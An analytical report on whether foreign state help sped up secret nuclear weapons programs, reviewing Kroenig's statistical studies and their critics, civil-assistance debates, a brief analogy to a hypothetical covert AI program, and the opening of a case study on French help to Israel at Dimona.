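# Foreign state assistance and the speed of secret weapons programs

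## What outside help to a secret weapons program consists of, and how it could save time

Several states that built nuclear weapons in secret had help from another state. The Soviet Union helped China in the late 1950s, France helped Israel at about the same time, and China later helped Pakistan. Political scientists disagree about how much such help matters, including whether it lets a state build the weapon sooner and by how many years.

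The dates of Israel's program show why many people think outside help saves time. According to the political scientist Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Israel had an atomic energy commission, a small research reactor and little else in 1958. French help began in 1958 or 1959 (he gives both dates) and ran until 1965. Israel had assembled its first weapon by 1967, and the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)* also gives the date as circa 1967.

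Israel began with almost nothing and had a bomb in about nine years, and French help is a natural explanation for the speed. But any estimate of how many years that help saved rests on a guess. Without it, Israel might have needed fifteen years, or thirty, or it might have given up under American pressure.

In this report, a patron is a state that knowingly helps another state's secret weapons program, and the recipient is the state it helps. Smugglers and spies can also supply a program, but they are not patrons.

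### The two routes to fissile material

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Neither occurs naturally in usable form, so a state has to make one of them or get it from another producer.

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Less than 1 percent is uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent is called low-enriched and often fuels power reactors, while uranium at 20 percent or more is called highly enriched and has mainly military uses, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons*. Plutonium builds up in uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and reprocessing separates it from the used fuel. American scientists developed reprocessing for the wartime bomb project and only later found civilian uses for it, according to the Center for Arms Control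 and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). Because both processes have civilian uses, a government buying an enrichment or reprocessing plant can say it is for reactor fuel, and the government selling it can claim to accept that explanation.

Making the fissile material is usually the slowest part of the work. *Nuclear 101*, a primer from the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), ranks it as the most significant technical hurdle, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) makes much the same judgment. About 80 percent of the money for the American wartime project went to plants to produce fissile material, and 4 percent went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, according to the history site Nuclear Secrecy Blog. Oak Ridge, where the uranium plants stood, cost nearly $1.2 billion in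 the money of the time, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Spending is a loose guide to time, though, since a rich state can build several plants at once.

A 2005 survey by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, examined how long enrichment and reprocessing programs took. The political scientist Scott Sagan reproduces its results in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (2010). Of 19 countries that took an interest in reprocessing, 13 produced more than gram quantities of plutonium, and significant production took ten years on average. For the gas centrifuge, the enrichment method that interested the most countries, 7 of 18 succeeded, and the average was fourteen years. Sagan distrusts these averages because they combine advanced industrial states with poor ones, and early programs with later ones that faced much stricter export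 controls. He agrees with the laboratory that the time varies widely and depends heavily on a state's own industrial maturity or on help from a state that already has the technology.

*Swords from Plowshares* (1977), by Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues, isolates the effect of fissile material more directly. It estimated that a state that already had access to fissile material was one year from a bomb, a state with a reactor but no way of getting plutonium out of its fuel was four years away, and a state with no nuclear experience was six or more years away. Sagan thinks six is too low, and the book describes its figures as rough approximations from American experience. If they are even roughly right, getting the material takes most of the time needed to build a bomb. Secrecy also makes the dates that such studies depend on unreliable. The book listed Israel among the states four years from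 a bomb, a decade after Israel had probably built its first one.

### What counts as sensitive assistance

Kroenig's term for the help at issue is sensitive nuclear assistance. He means by it the transfer, from a capable supplier state to a state without nuclear weapons, of the key materials and technologies that an arsenal requires. It takes any of these forms:

- help with designing and building nuclear weapons;
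- significant quantities of weapons-grade fissile material;
- help with building enrichment or reprocessing plants that could produce weapons-grade material, including the supply of key components for them.

He leaves out bombers and ballistic missiles, even though they could carry a weapon. He also leaves out scientific exchanges (which cover most ordinary training), help with finding and mining uranium, fuel services, and the construction of research and power reactors. Most of these are forms of civil nuclear assistance, the help with reactors, training or fuel that one state openly gives another.

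Kroenig admits that the line between sensitive and other assistance is often unclear in practice. He excludes reactors of any size, so at Dimona, the French-built complex in Israel, the reprocessing plant counts as sensitive but the reactor that fed it does not. The supplier must also be a state. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, a summary of a talk Kroenig gave, contains the phrase "state-sponsored transfers". He includes the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's exports to Iran, Libya and North Korea because he holds that senior Pakistani officials backed them. Anyone who thinks Khan acted without state backing would have to remove those cases.

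### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids

The main international law on such help is the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, in force since March 1970. It divides its members into nuclear-weapon states, which had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and non-nuclear-weapon states.

Under Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear-weapon states undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and not "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a state without them to make or acquire them. Under Article II, the other members undertake not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek or receive help in making them. Under Article III, no member may provide fissionable material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, for peaceful use in a state without nuclear weapons unless the material is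 under safeguards, the inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Article IV protects civil assistance by recognizing members' right to peaceful nuclear energy and to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for it.

Under Kroenig's definition, a treaty member that sells an inspected reprocessing plant for a declared civilian purpose is giving sensitive nuclear assistance, even though the sale alone does not break the treaty. His list of recipients includes Japan, which received French help with reprocessing from 1971 and has no nuclear weapons. Article I binds only the nuclear-weapon states, so a member without weapons that secretly helped a neighbor's weapons program might violate Article III but not Article I.

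Three recipients of help had a weapon by 2000 (China, Israel and Pakistan), and in all three cases the help fell outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Soviet help to China and French help to Israel came before the treaty existed. The Arms Control Association records that China and France joined only in 1992 and that Israel and Pakistan never have, so neither China nor Pakistan broke a treaty promise when China helped Pakistan in the 1980s. Israel had reason to hide its program from the United States, which opposed it, but it was not breaching the treaty. When a government secretly breaks an agreement it has signed, its partners have a right to inspect it and legal grounds to punish it. Iraq was in this position before 1991 and did not get a weapon. North Korea was also in this position, but it did get one. By Kroenig's dating, it received Pakistani enrichment help from 1997, while it was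 still a member. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a device in 2006.

### Four ways in which help could work

Designs for enrichment plants and the more advanced kinds of weapon are not public, so an unaided state has to work them out without knowing beforehand which approach will succeed. Between 1981 and 1991, Iraq tried and abandoned several ways of enriching uranium before it settled on one. A patron can hand over a design that already works, which the recipient's engineers can copy instead of inventing their own. Kroenig lists this first among his reasons why help matters, and he cites the common view that Pakistan would have had great difficulty designing its weapon without China's help.

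Drawings and manuals leave out tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing, such as recognizing the sound of a machine that is about to fail or knowing which written tolerances really matter. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that weapons programs depend on such skill. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery concluded from this in 2005 that a recipient with the equipment but without long experience of a weapons program will still struggle. Kroenig replies that a patron can send people as well. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully running. Both positions imply that parts are worth much more when engineers come with them, but they differ on how often patrons sent engineers.

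Help can also cost the recipient little. Between 1958 and 1960 the Soviet Union "loaned" China key components for its enrichment and reprocessing plants, partly, according to Kroenig, because Moscow feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland and wanted China better able to deter one. But saving money saves time only if a lack of money was holding the program back, or if the recipient spends the savings on going faster. Iraq spent many billions of dollars without producing a weapon.

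Finally, a shorter program gives other governments less time to find it and stop it. *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?* (Highsmith 2023) describes the penalties in American law. A country that receives enrichment or reprocessing equipment loses American economic and military assistance, though the president may waive this penalty. A state that explodes a device also loses arms sales, government credit and American bank loans to its government, and the president cannot waive those penalties. Other governments have used force, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981. Kroenig cites Israel's own program as an example of escaping such pressure, because by the time American intelligence agencies understood how far it had gone, Washington had few options left. This advantage is mostly a result of speed, so it cannot also be evidence of speed. It saves time itself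 only when an embargo or a raid would otherwise have set the program back.

### Likelier, sooner, harder to detect

Foreign help could make a secret weapons program more likely to succeed, quicker to succeed, or harder to detect, and it could have any of these effects without the others. Accounts of foreign help tend to conflate them. A rich industrial state with plenty of engineers might get its weapon with or without a patron, in which case help would affect only the date. A poor state might never succeed alone, so there would be no unaided date from which to count the years saved.

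Outside help may well make a secret program easier to detect. Equipment has to cross borders, foreign engineers need somewhere to live, and officials in a second government know about the project and may quarrel over it. Kroenig, in arguing that his data have few gaps, observes that transfers states try to keep secret generally become known within a few years. A few years may be enough for the recipient, but the program would then have succeeded by finishing before it was discovered, which again depends on speed.

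Kroenig estimates that sensitive assistance raises a state's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by more than 700 percent, but turning that figure into a number of years saved requires further assumptions. The estimate comes from a model of the risk in each year. A recipient that got its weapon five years early and one that would never have had a weapon without help both enter his data in the same way, as an acquisition in a particular year.

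### Time saved and the critical path

The time saved is the difference between the date on which a program succeeded and the date on which it would have succeeded without help. Writing $T_1$ for the first date and $T_0$ for the second, it is

$$S = T_0 - T_1.$$

Historians can usually find $T_1$, the time a program took with help, to within a year or two. Nobody can observe $T_0$, the time it would have taken without help. There is also no clean comparison group, because every nuclear state had some help. Sagan, following the historian Itty Abraham, notes that even the United States and the Soviet Union drew on German scientists, scientists from allied nations and spies. Estimates of $T_0$ therefore come from states that had less help, from the judgment of people who took part, or from a schedule of the work.

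A project schedule shows why some outside help saves years and some saves no time. The schedule lists each task, how long it takes, and which other tasks must finish before it can start. The earliest a task can finish is its own duration after the last of those prerequisites is done. The project's end date is therefore set by the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks with the longest total duration. Every task off that path has slack, meaning it could take somewhat longer without delaying the project.

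The tasks and durations in this toy project are invented. The project needs a factory-made product and a design, and somebody must then put the two together.

| Task | Years | Waits for | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the staff | 1 | nothing | year 1 |
| Build the factory | 4 | staff | year 5 |
| Make enough of the product | 2 | factory | year 7 |
| Work out the design | 3 | staff | year 4 |
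| Assemble | 1 | staff, product and design | year 8 |

The critical path runs through the staff, the factory, the product and the assembly, and takes eight years. The design is ready in year 4 but isn't needed until year 7. A patron could help in various ways.

| What the patron gives | Project ends | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| A finished design | year 8 | none |
| Help that halves the time to build the factory | year 6 | 2 years |
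| The product itself, at the start | year 5 | 3 years |
| The product itself, at the end of year 6 | year 7 | 1 year |
| The product and the design, at the start | year 2 | 6 years |

A finished design does not by itself bring the end date closer, because the product takes longer to make, though the transfer may look impressive to an intelligence agency that hears of it. The product is the most valuable single gift because it is the slowest thing to make. It replaces six years of work but saves only three, because the design then becomes the slowest part. The time a gift saves therefore depends on what the recipient already has, and a design saves three years for a recipient that already has the product.

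An offer of help can also delay a program. Suppose the patron promises the product, the recipient puts off building its own factory for two years, and the patron then backs out. The project ends in year 10, two years later than it would have without the offer.

The toy example leaves out that tasks in real programs compete for the same people. If a state is given the design, the engineers who would have drawn it may be able to work on the factory instead, which may shorten the critical path after all. *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown and colleagues, 2006) allows for limits of this kind. It treats a first small batch of weapons as an industrial project, estimates the time, labor, energy and money each task would take, and uses project-management software to find the earliest possible end date at two levels of resources. Sagan reports the results as about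 338 weeks (six and a half years) at a normal pace and 260 weeks (five years) for a crash program, so the extra resources saved 78 weeks, a little under a quarter. The same method can be used to estimate the effect of a patron's help by removing the steps that the help lets a state skip.

The 338-week figure, about six and a half years, is not the $T_0$ of any actual state. Treating it as Israel's would imply that French help slowed Israel down, since Israel took about nine years with that help. The model project also starts with uranium ore in hand and takes the uranium route, while Israel took the plutonium route and first had to acquire a reactor. Sagan adds that the estimates rest on American experience and could be too short or too long, because they assume competence that many new programs lack and careful testing that a government in a hurry could skip. A schedule is useful for finding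 out which kind of help would shorten the work, but a program's own history is a better guide to how many years a patron saved it.

### A covert AI program

The same questions would arise for artificial intelligence if governments agreed to limit it. A covert AI program is AI development that a state hides from the other parties to an international agreement that forbids or limits it. A patron here is a state that knowingly helps another state's AI program. It might lend compute, the computing power for training and running AI models. It might hand over model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model. A state needs no patron to get an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. A patron might also send researchers, who bring tacit knowledge.

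No treaty now restricts AI development, so a covert AI program would have no agreement to breach. Any claim about how a patron might speed up such a program applies only if governments make a treaty.

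## Statistical studies of assisted and unassisted nuclear programs

Few states have tried to build nuclear weapons. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 that at least explored the possibility, 17 that launched a program and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. Statistical studies of whether foreign assistance speeds up a program therefore have about ten successes to work with, and classifying two or three states differently can change the result.

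### Kroenig's twelve recipients

Kroenig estimated that sensitive nuclear assistance raises the risk of acquiring the bomb by more than 700 percent, using a dataset with one entry per country per year from 1945 to 2000. His main models use 5,901 of these country-years, from 156 countries. For each, he recorded whether the state acquired nuclear weapons that year, meaning that it first exploded a device or, if it did not test at once, first assembled a deliverable weapon. He also recorded whether it had ever received sensitive assistance, counting a transfer only when at least two sources confirmed it.

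He found twelve recipients. The table gives his dates and suppliers, and what has become of each state's weapons effort. Several of the later dates come from Jo and Gartzke's *Codebook and Data Notes* (2006), which lists the start and end dates of every weapons program they could identify.

| Recipient | First sensitive help | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1958, Soviet Union | Tested a device in 1964 |
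| Israel | 1959, France | Had a weapon by 1966 or 1967 |
| Japan | 1971, France | No weapons program since 1945 |
| Pakistan | 1974, France, and later China | Had a weapon between 1987 and 1990, tested in 1998 |
| Taiwan | 1975, France | Dismantled its reprocessing facilities in 1976 |
| Iraq | 1976, Italy | Lost its program after the 1991 Gulf War |
| Brazil | 1979, Germany | Ended its weapons work in 1990 |
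| Egypt | 1980, France | No weapon |
| Iran | 1984, China, and later Pakistan | No known weapon |
| Algeria | 1986, China | No weapon |
| Libya | 1997, Pakistan | Gave up its program in 2003 |
| North Korea | 1997, Pakistan | Tested a device in 2006 |

Four of the twelve have nuclear weapons today. Three of them already had weapons by the end of 2000, when Kroenig's data end. The fourth, North Korea, is still expanding its nuclear and missile programs, according to Albessard (2026). By Kroenig's count, six other states acquired nuclear weapons in the same period without sensitive assistance: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, India and South Africa.

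Kroenig measures help as a yes or no, and a state that has received any counts as assisted in every later year. This leaves out a lot, as Egypt shows. His article presents Egypt as a state that failed because it had no supplier, after the Soviet Union and China both turned it down, but his own list of assistance includes French reprocessing help to Egypt in 1980. He writes that Iraq and Taiwan received only a little sensitive help, but they count the same in his models as China, which got key parts for both an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant.

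The data in Kroenig's models stop in 2000, so North Korea counts as an assisted state without a bomb. Extending the data to 2006 would make it a fourth assisted success, but Pakistani help probably did little for the 2006 test. The political scientist Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), recounts that North Korea began building a reactor suited to making plutonium in 1980 and had started on a reprocessing plant by 1989. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that it had probably already produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Analysts generally believe that the 2006 device used plutonium. If they are right, the enrichment technology that arrived from 1997 onward did not speed up the test. A weapon design could have, and many people suspect that Pakistan supplied one, but Kroenig found no firm evidence that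 it did. Nobody appears to have re-estimated his models since 2020 with the North Korean test included. Simply adding the test would attribute to Pakistani help a success that it may hardly have affected.

### What the models estimate

Kroenig uses a Cox proportional-hazards model, a standard tool for data on how long it takes for something to happen. The hazard here is the chance that a state acquires the bomb in a given year, provided it has not done so already. The model writes the hazard for state $i$ in year $t$ as

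$$h_i(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x_i},$$

where $h_0(t)$ is a baseline chance that can rise and fall over time in any way, $x_i$ is 1 if the state has received help and 0 if it has not, and $\beta$ is the coefficient that the data determine. For two states that differ only in having had help, the baseline cancels out, and the ratio of their chances is $e^{\beta}$, the hazard ratio. A ratio of 4.4 means that the assisted state is 4.4 times as likely to get the bomb in any year, or in other words that its risk is 340 percent higher.

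The full model also includes a state's income per head, its industrial capacity, whether it has a long-standing rival or a nuclear-armed ally, how democratic it is, and how open it is to trade. Kroenig ran versions with and without these variables, and one restricted to the 18 countries that had weapons programs according to Jo and Gartzke's dates. The ranges in the last column follow from his published standard errors.

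| Comparison | Coefficient | Hazard ratio | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states, help only | 3.323 | 27.7 | 4.3 to 179 |
| All states, with controls | 2.093 | 8.1 | 2.3 to 28 |
| States with weapons programs, with controls | 1.478 | 4.4 | 1.1 to 17 |
| Matched sample | 2.552 | 12.8 | 1.7 to 96 |

Kroenig reports the ratio of 8.1 as an increase of 711 percent and the ratio of 4.4 as an increase of 338 percent. For the matched sample he reports an increase of more than 1,200 percent, but a risk 12.8 times as high is an increase of about 1,180 percent. He seems to have expressed the ratio itself as a percentage there.

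The estimate for states with weapons programs is the most useful for judging whether foreign help speeds up a program. Most of the 156 countries never wanted the bomb, and states that do want it are more likely to seek an enrichment plant. A comparison across all states therefore counts some of the effect of wanting the bomb as an effect of help. Restricting the sample to states that were trying to build one removes part of this confusion and lowers the estimate by almost half. The remaining effect could be anywhere from trivial to very large.

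Industrial capacity had a much larger estimated effect than foreign assistance. Kroenig counts a state as industrially capable if it makes its own steel and has more than 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity. In the full model, such states had about 31 times the yearly risk of acquiring nuclear weapons of similar states that did not meet both criteria. Dividing the ratio for assistance by the ratio for industrial capacity implies that an assisted state without that capacity had about a quarter of the risk of an unassisted state with it. Among states with weapons programs, the figure was about a sixth.

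Three assisted successes, China, Israel and Pakistan, are a thin basis for any of these numbers. Kroenig's result held when he removed any one of these countries from the data, but the effect of help was no longer statistically significant when he removed any two. He finds this unsurprising, since removing two leaves a single assisted success. It also means that the statistical finding would not hold if a historian showed that help changed little in two of the three countries. Miller, citing a review by the political scientist Mark Bell, notes that quantitative studies have identified more than thirty apparently significant predictors of proliferation, which is several for every state that ever acquired a weapon.

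The years a study covers also matter. The political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow fitted statistical models of proliferation to one period at a time and tested how well they predicted other periods. He concluded that the underlying causes have shifted, so an average over 1945 to 2000 may not describe any period very well. Dalton (2026) points out that the nuclear ambitions of Israel, India and Pakistan mostly predate the international rules against proliferation.

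### Turning a yearly risk into years

To see what a hazard ratio would mean for a program's schedule, suppose that an unaided program has a 2 percent chance of succeeding in any given year. The figure is invented. Kroenig's ratio of 4.4 raises it to 8.8 percent. If the chance is the same every year, the average wait is one divided by that chance:

$$\frac{1}{0.02} = 50 \text{ years}, \qquad \frac{1}{0.02 \times 4.4} \approx 11 \text{ years}.$$

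Help would then save about 39 years, but the same ratio gives quite different savings under other invented assumptions about the unaided program.

| Yearly chance without help | Average wait without help | Average wait with help | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 200 | 45 | 155 |
| 2 percent | 50 | 11 | 39 |
| 10 percent | 10 | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| None for five years, then 20 percent | 10 | 6.1 | 3.9 |

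(Multiplying a yearly chance in this way is only approximate when the chance is large.) The last two programs both take ten years on average without help, but the same hazard ratio saves nearly eight years in one and four in the other. In the last program nobody can finish in the first five years, even with a patron. That is closer to how a bomb program works, since a factory takes time to build however good its blueprints are. The Cox model cannot show which row is right. Researchers like it because it estimates the ratio without assuming anything about the shape of the baseline, but calculating the years saved requires knowing the baseline.

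Programs also end in failure. Suppose that each year an unaided state has a 2 percent chance of success and an 8 percent chance of giving up. One in five such programs eventually succeeds, after ten years on average. If help multiplies the chance of success by 4.4 and leaves the chance of giving up unchanged, about 52 percent of programs succeed, after six years on average. The hazard ratio is the same as before, but most of the benefit is now a better chance of ever finishing, and successful programs finish only four years sooner.

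A further assumption is that help multiplies the chance of acquiring a weapon by the same factor every year. Way and Weeks (2012), who used Cox models to study why dictatorships start weapons programs, tested this assumption on their own data and found no reason to reject it. Kroenig's article reports no such test. The assumption looks doubtful for some kinds of help. The value of a weapon design, for example, depends on whether the state already has fissile material.

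### Matching, and which states patrons choose

The countries that received assistance differed from those that did not. They were above Kroenig's industrial threshold in about three-quarters of the country-years with assistance, against 23 percent of other country-years, and had a long-standing rivalry with another state in three-quarters, against 27 percent. When two groups differ this much, a statistical model can estimate what a state like Pakistan would have done without help only by extrapolating from states very unlike it.

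Matching avoids the guess by discarding most of the data. For each country-year with assistance, a computer program selects the unassisted country-year most similar to it in wealth, industry, rivalry, alliances, democracy and trade. The same unassisted year can be selected more than once. This left Kroenig with 280 observations from 48 countries. Of the assisted years, 75 percent were above the industrial threshold and 77 percent had a rival, compared with 73 and 74 percent of the unassisted years. Running the Cox model on these observations gave the ratio of 12.8. Because this was larger than the ratio in the unmatched data, Kroenig concluded that his first estimate was, if anything, too low.

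That conclusion goes too far. Matching makes two groups alike only in the characteristics the researcher includes, and the desire for nuclear weapons was not included. Pakistan in a given year of the 1970s could be paired with an equally poor and threatened state that had no interest in the bomb. Kroenig used matching only as an extra check, and he notes that methodologists disagree about how to apply it to data that follow the same countries over time. The ratio of 4.4 for states with weapons programs deserves more weight than the matched figure because it compares only states that were trying to build the bomb.

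Neither method deals fully with the fact that patrons choose whom to help. Kroenig, in *Exporting the Bomb*, found that the supplier's strategic position best explained these choices. States were more likely to give sensitive help when they shared an enemy with the recipient, when they were less vulnerable to superpower pressure, and when they were not much more powerful than the recipient. A state with a dangerous enemy has a strong reason to want the bomb and might have spent heavily on it without help, so some of the apparent effect of assistance may be due to the recipient's fear of its enemy. Kroenig's control for rivalry accounts for part of this, but it records only whether a rivalry existed, which is a weak measure of how frightened a government was.

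There is also a bias in the other direction. States with good engineers and plenty of steel have less need to ask for a reprocessing plant, so the states that request help may mostly be ones that were going to struggle. That would make help look less effective than it was. The published estimates do not show which bias is larger.

### How long the programs took

A simpler approach is to count the years from the start of each program to its first device. The start dates below come from Jo and Gartzke, as do the end dates for Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, which mark when each state first had a weapon. For the other states, the end date is the first nuclear test.

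| State | First sensitive help | Program began | First device | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | none | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | none | 1943 | 1949 | 6 |
| France | none | 1954 | 1960 | 6 |
| South Africa | none | 1971 | 1979 | 8 |
| India | none | 1964 | 1974 | 10 |
| Britain | none | 1941 | 1952 | 11 |
| China | 1958 | 1956 | 1964 | 8 |
| Israel | 1959 | 1955 | 1966 | 11 |
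| Pakistan | 1974 | 1972 | 1987 | 15 |
| North Korea | 1997 | 1982 | 2006 | 24 |

The unassisted programs took 7.3 years on average, while the assisted programs of China, Israel and Pakistan took 11.3 years. Including North Korea raises the assisted average to 14.5 years.

Some of the dates are disputable. Jo and Gartzke dated a program from the year a state's highest leader authorized it, where they could find that year. For most of the states that hid their programs, they used the year nuclear activity visibly increased. They treat India's program as having lapsed in 1966 and restarted in 1972, and they hold that India had no usable weapons until 1988. Counted from 1972, India's program took two years to reach its 1974 test or sixteen to reach usable weapons. The unassisted average is then 6 or 8.3 years, respectively, still shorter than the assisted average. Kroenig's dates for the first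 weapons of Israel (1967) and Pakistan (1990) only lengthen the assisted programs.

The recipients were also much poorer than the unassisted states as a group. Way and Weeks name North Korea, Mao's China and Pakistan among the very poor countries to pursue the bomb, and by Jo and Gartzke's dates Israel had the smallest economy of any state that ever started a program. The unassisted group includes the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, all large industrial powers. If industry raises the chance of success as much as Kroenig estimates, Pakistan could have saved many years through foreign help and still taken longer than France. The three wartime programs also received a priority and budgets that few later governments could match.

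Counting only successful programs biases the comparison further, because help that rescues weak programs can make assisted programs look slow. Suppose that Pakistan would never have finished without China's help. That help then adds a fifteen-year program to the table that would otherwise be absent, which raises the average for assisted programs.

The overall success rates also offer little support for the idea that help matters. Miller lists 17 states that have pursued nuclear weapons since 1954. Of the ten that Kroenig counts as recipients of sensitive assistance, four succeeded (40 percent), including North Korea. Of the seven that received none, three succeeded (43 percent). Kroenig's positive estimate for states with weapons programs therefore depends largely on his adjustments for wealth and industry, though these are reasonable.

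Recipients look faster when their programs are timed from the arrival of help. China had a device six years after Soviet help began, and Israel had one seven years after French help began. Pakistan got its weapon six years after 1981, when Kroenig dates the start of China's transfers. But these intervals leave out any work each state had already done on its own, and unassisted programs have no equivalent starting point for comparison.

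### Civil help

Fuhrmann (2009) argued in *Spreading Temptation* that civil nuclear assistance, which Kroenig left out of his measure, also spreads weapons. Using more than 2,000 bilateral civil cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, he found that countries receiving help were more likely to start weapons programs and to finish them, especially if they faced security threats. He concluded that even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk, citing India and Pakistan as examples.

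Kroenig's own data suggested the opposite. In a footnote, he reports that countries that had ever received foreign help building a research or power reactor were less likely to acquire weapons in every model, though the difference was statistically significant only in some. He suggests that the Non-Proliferation Treaty may be working as intended, with governments giving up the weapons option in exchange for help with reactors. Kroenig and three others responded to Fuhrmann the following year in an exchange of letters, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, to which Fuhrmann also contributed. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, examined the same question through the history of Tito's Yugoslavia.

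Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Fuhrmann counted agreements, and Miller points out that more than twenty countries in his data signed agreements on nuclear power without starting to build a power reactor. In a 2012 book, Fuhrmann separated the agreements by type and still found that those on nuclear energy were associated with more pursuit of weapons. But the cause may run the other way, since a government that is thinking about the bomb may sign such agreements for that reason.

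Miller instead compared countries with and without a power reactor running or under construction. Those with one started weapons programs in 0.51 percent of country-years, against 0.20 percent for the others. After he controlled for wealth and industry, the difference shrank and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In seven of his nine models, countries with nuclear energy programs were, if anything, less likely to pursue weapons. He admits that with so few cases his tests could miss a modest effect.

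Miller's success rates also differ little between the two groups. Of the states that pursued weapons, four of the nine with energy programs acquired them, as did three of the eight without. When Miller repeated the comparison with Bleek's codings, the success rate was 50 percent with an energy program and 60 percent without. Again, the coding of a single state can change the result. If North Korea counts as having had an energy program, because an international consortium briefly worked on a reactor there in 2002 and 2003, Miller's own rates become 50 percent with a program and 28.5 percent without, which would support the view that energy programs help. With Bleek's codings, the same change gives 55 and 50 percent.

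The stage of a program that a study examines also matters. Bleek (2010), in *Why Do States Proliferate?*, treats exploring, pursuing and acquiring the bomb as separate outcomes. Civil help could plausibly encourage a government to start a weapons program, by giving it trained physicists and a reactor, but do little to help it finish sooner. Finding more programs after civil help therefore does not show that those programs ran faster.

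Miller explains his weak results by arguing that an open energy program attracts attention. He used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments, covering 15 countries, that Montgomery and Adam Mount had graded for accuracy. American agencies underestimated the progress of weapons programs in 14.8 percent of assessments when the country also had a nuclear energy program, and in 51.5 percent when it did not. They overestimated progress in 48.1 percent of assessments when the country had an energy program and in 15.2 percent when it did not, so greater suspicion explains at least part of the difference. The set also includes only assessments that the government chose to declassify. Countries pursuing weapons faced American sanctions in 29 percent of years if they had an energy program and in 8.9 percent if they did not. Miller thinks sanctions rarely force a government to stop but can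 complicate a program and slow it.

On this account, open civil assistance speeds up a weapons program by helping its engineers learn faster, but it can also slow the program by letting other governments discover the work sooner and interfere. A patron that helps in secret can spare the recipient some of that interference, as France did for Israel, which had no energy program to draw attention.

In 2014, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied a narrower kind of civil help, the technical cooperation projects that the IAEA runs for its members. According to Miller's summary, they found that states receiving agency help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. The effect of this help is hard to determine, because a government already interested in the bomb has good reason to request fuel-cycle projects in particular.

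*Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* offers a formal model of why governments that oppose the spread of nuclear weapons would give technical help. In the model, help shortens the time a recipient needs, but the donor also learns how competent the recipient's scientists are and can decide more accurately what else to offer. Donors sometimes accept the risk to gain that knowledge. *Supply to Deny* defends nuclear supply more broadly, on the grounds that studies like Fuhrmann's have overshadowed how supply has helped nonproliferation.

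### Help that does not speed a program up

Alexander Montgomery, whose argument about tacit knowledge Kroenig had tried to answer, goes further than the other critics. In "Stop Helping Me: When Nuclear Assistance Impedes Nuclear Programs", he argues that assistance can slow a program down. Miller cites the chapter as a critique of the whole line of research that links supply to proliferation. If Montgomery is right about some recipients, Kroenig's ratio of 4.4 averages programs that assistance sped up with programs that it slowed down, and is not an accurate estimate for either group.

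Regimes that one man runs through personal loyalty may be the most likely to waste foreign help. Way and Weeks, drawing on Montgomery and Hymans, accept that such regimes can take much longer over a nuclear program. By the dates they use, Libya pursued the bomb from 1970 to 2003 without getting it. They test whether four long-time pursuers, Libya, North Korea, Iran and Iraq, distort their results, though they do not class Iran as a one-man regime. Kroenig lists all four as recipients of foreign help.

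Slow progress gives a state reason to seek help, so it does not follow that help slowed these programs down. Pakistani help reached Libya 27 years after its program began and North Korea 15 years after, when both programs were already slow. Iraq is a better test because it received help in 1976, three years after its program began by Jo and Gartzke's dating, and it still had no weapon when the Gulf War began in 1991. But Italy had supplied reprocessing technology, and Iraq turned to enrichment after the raid on Osiraq.

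## French help to Israel at Dimona

France supplied Israel with a reactor, a reprocessing plant and engineers to build both at Dimona, the site in the Negev desert where Israel made its plutonium. If foreign help can shorten a weapons program, the effect should be visible there. The historian Avner Cohen, who interviewed French participants in 1993, and William Burr of the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, have assembled much of the evidence. It comes mostly from American files and the memories of French participants, because Israel still neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons.

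### Israel before the 1957 agreement

Cohen and Burr (2015), in *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*, trace the project to 1955, when David Ben-Gurion returned as prime minister and asked Shimon Peres, the 32-year-old director general of the defense ministry, to find out whether Israel could build what it needed to make nuclear explosives.

Israel founded an atomic energy commission in 1952 and had some able chemists. The commission's chairman, Ernst David Bergmann, sold France a method for extracting uranium from poor ores. In Cohen's *Interview with Bertrand Goldschmidt* (1993), Goldschmidt, who later ran the French atomic commission's foreign relations, remembered a price of about sixty million old francs. Under a 1954 exchange agreement, Israel also received unpublished French reports and sent students to French nuclear centers.

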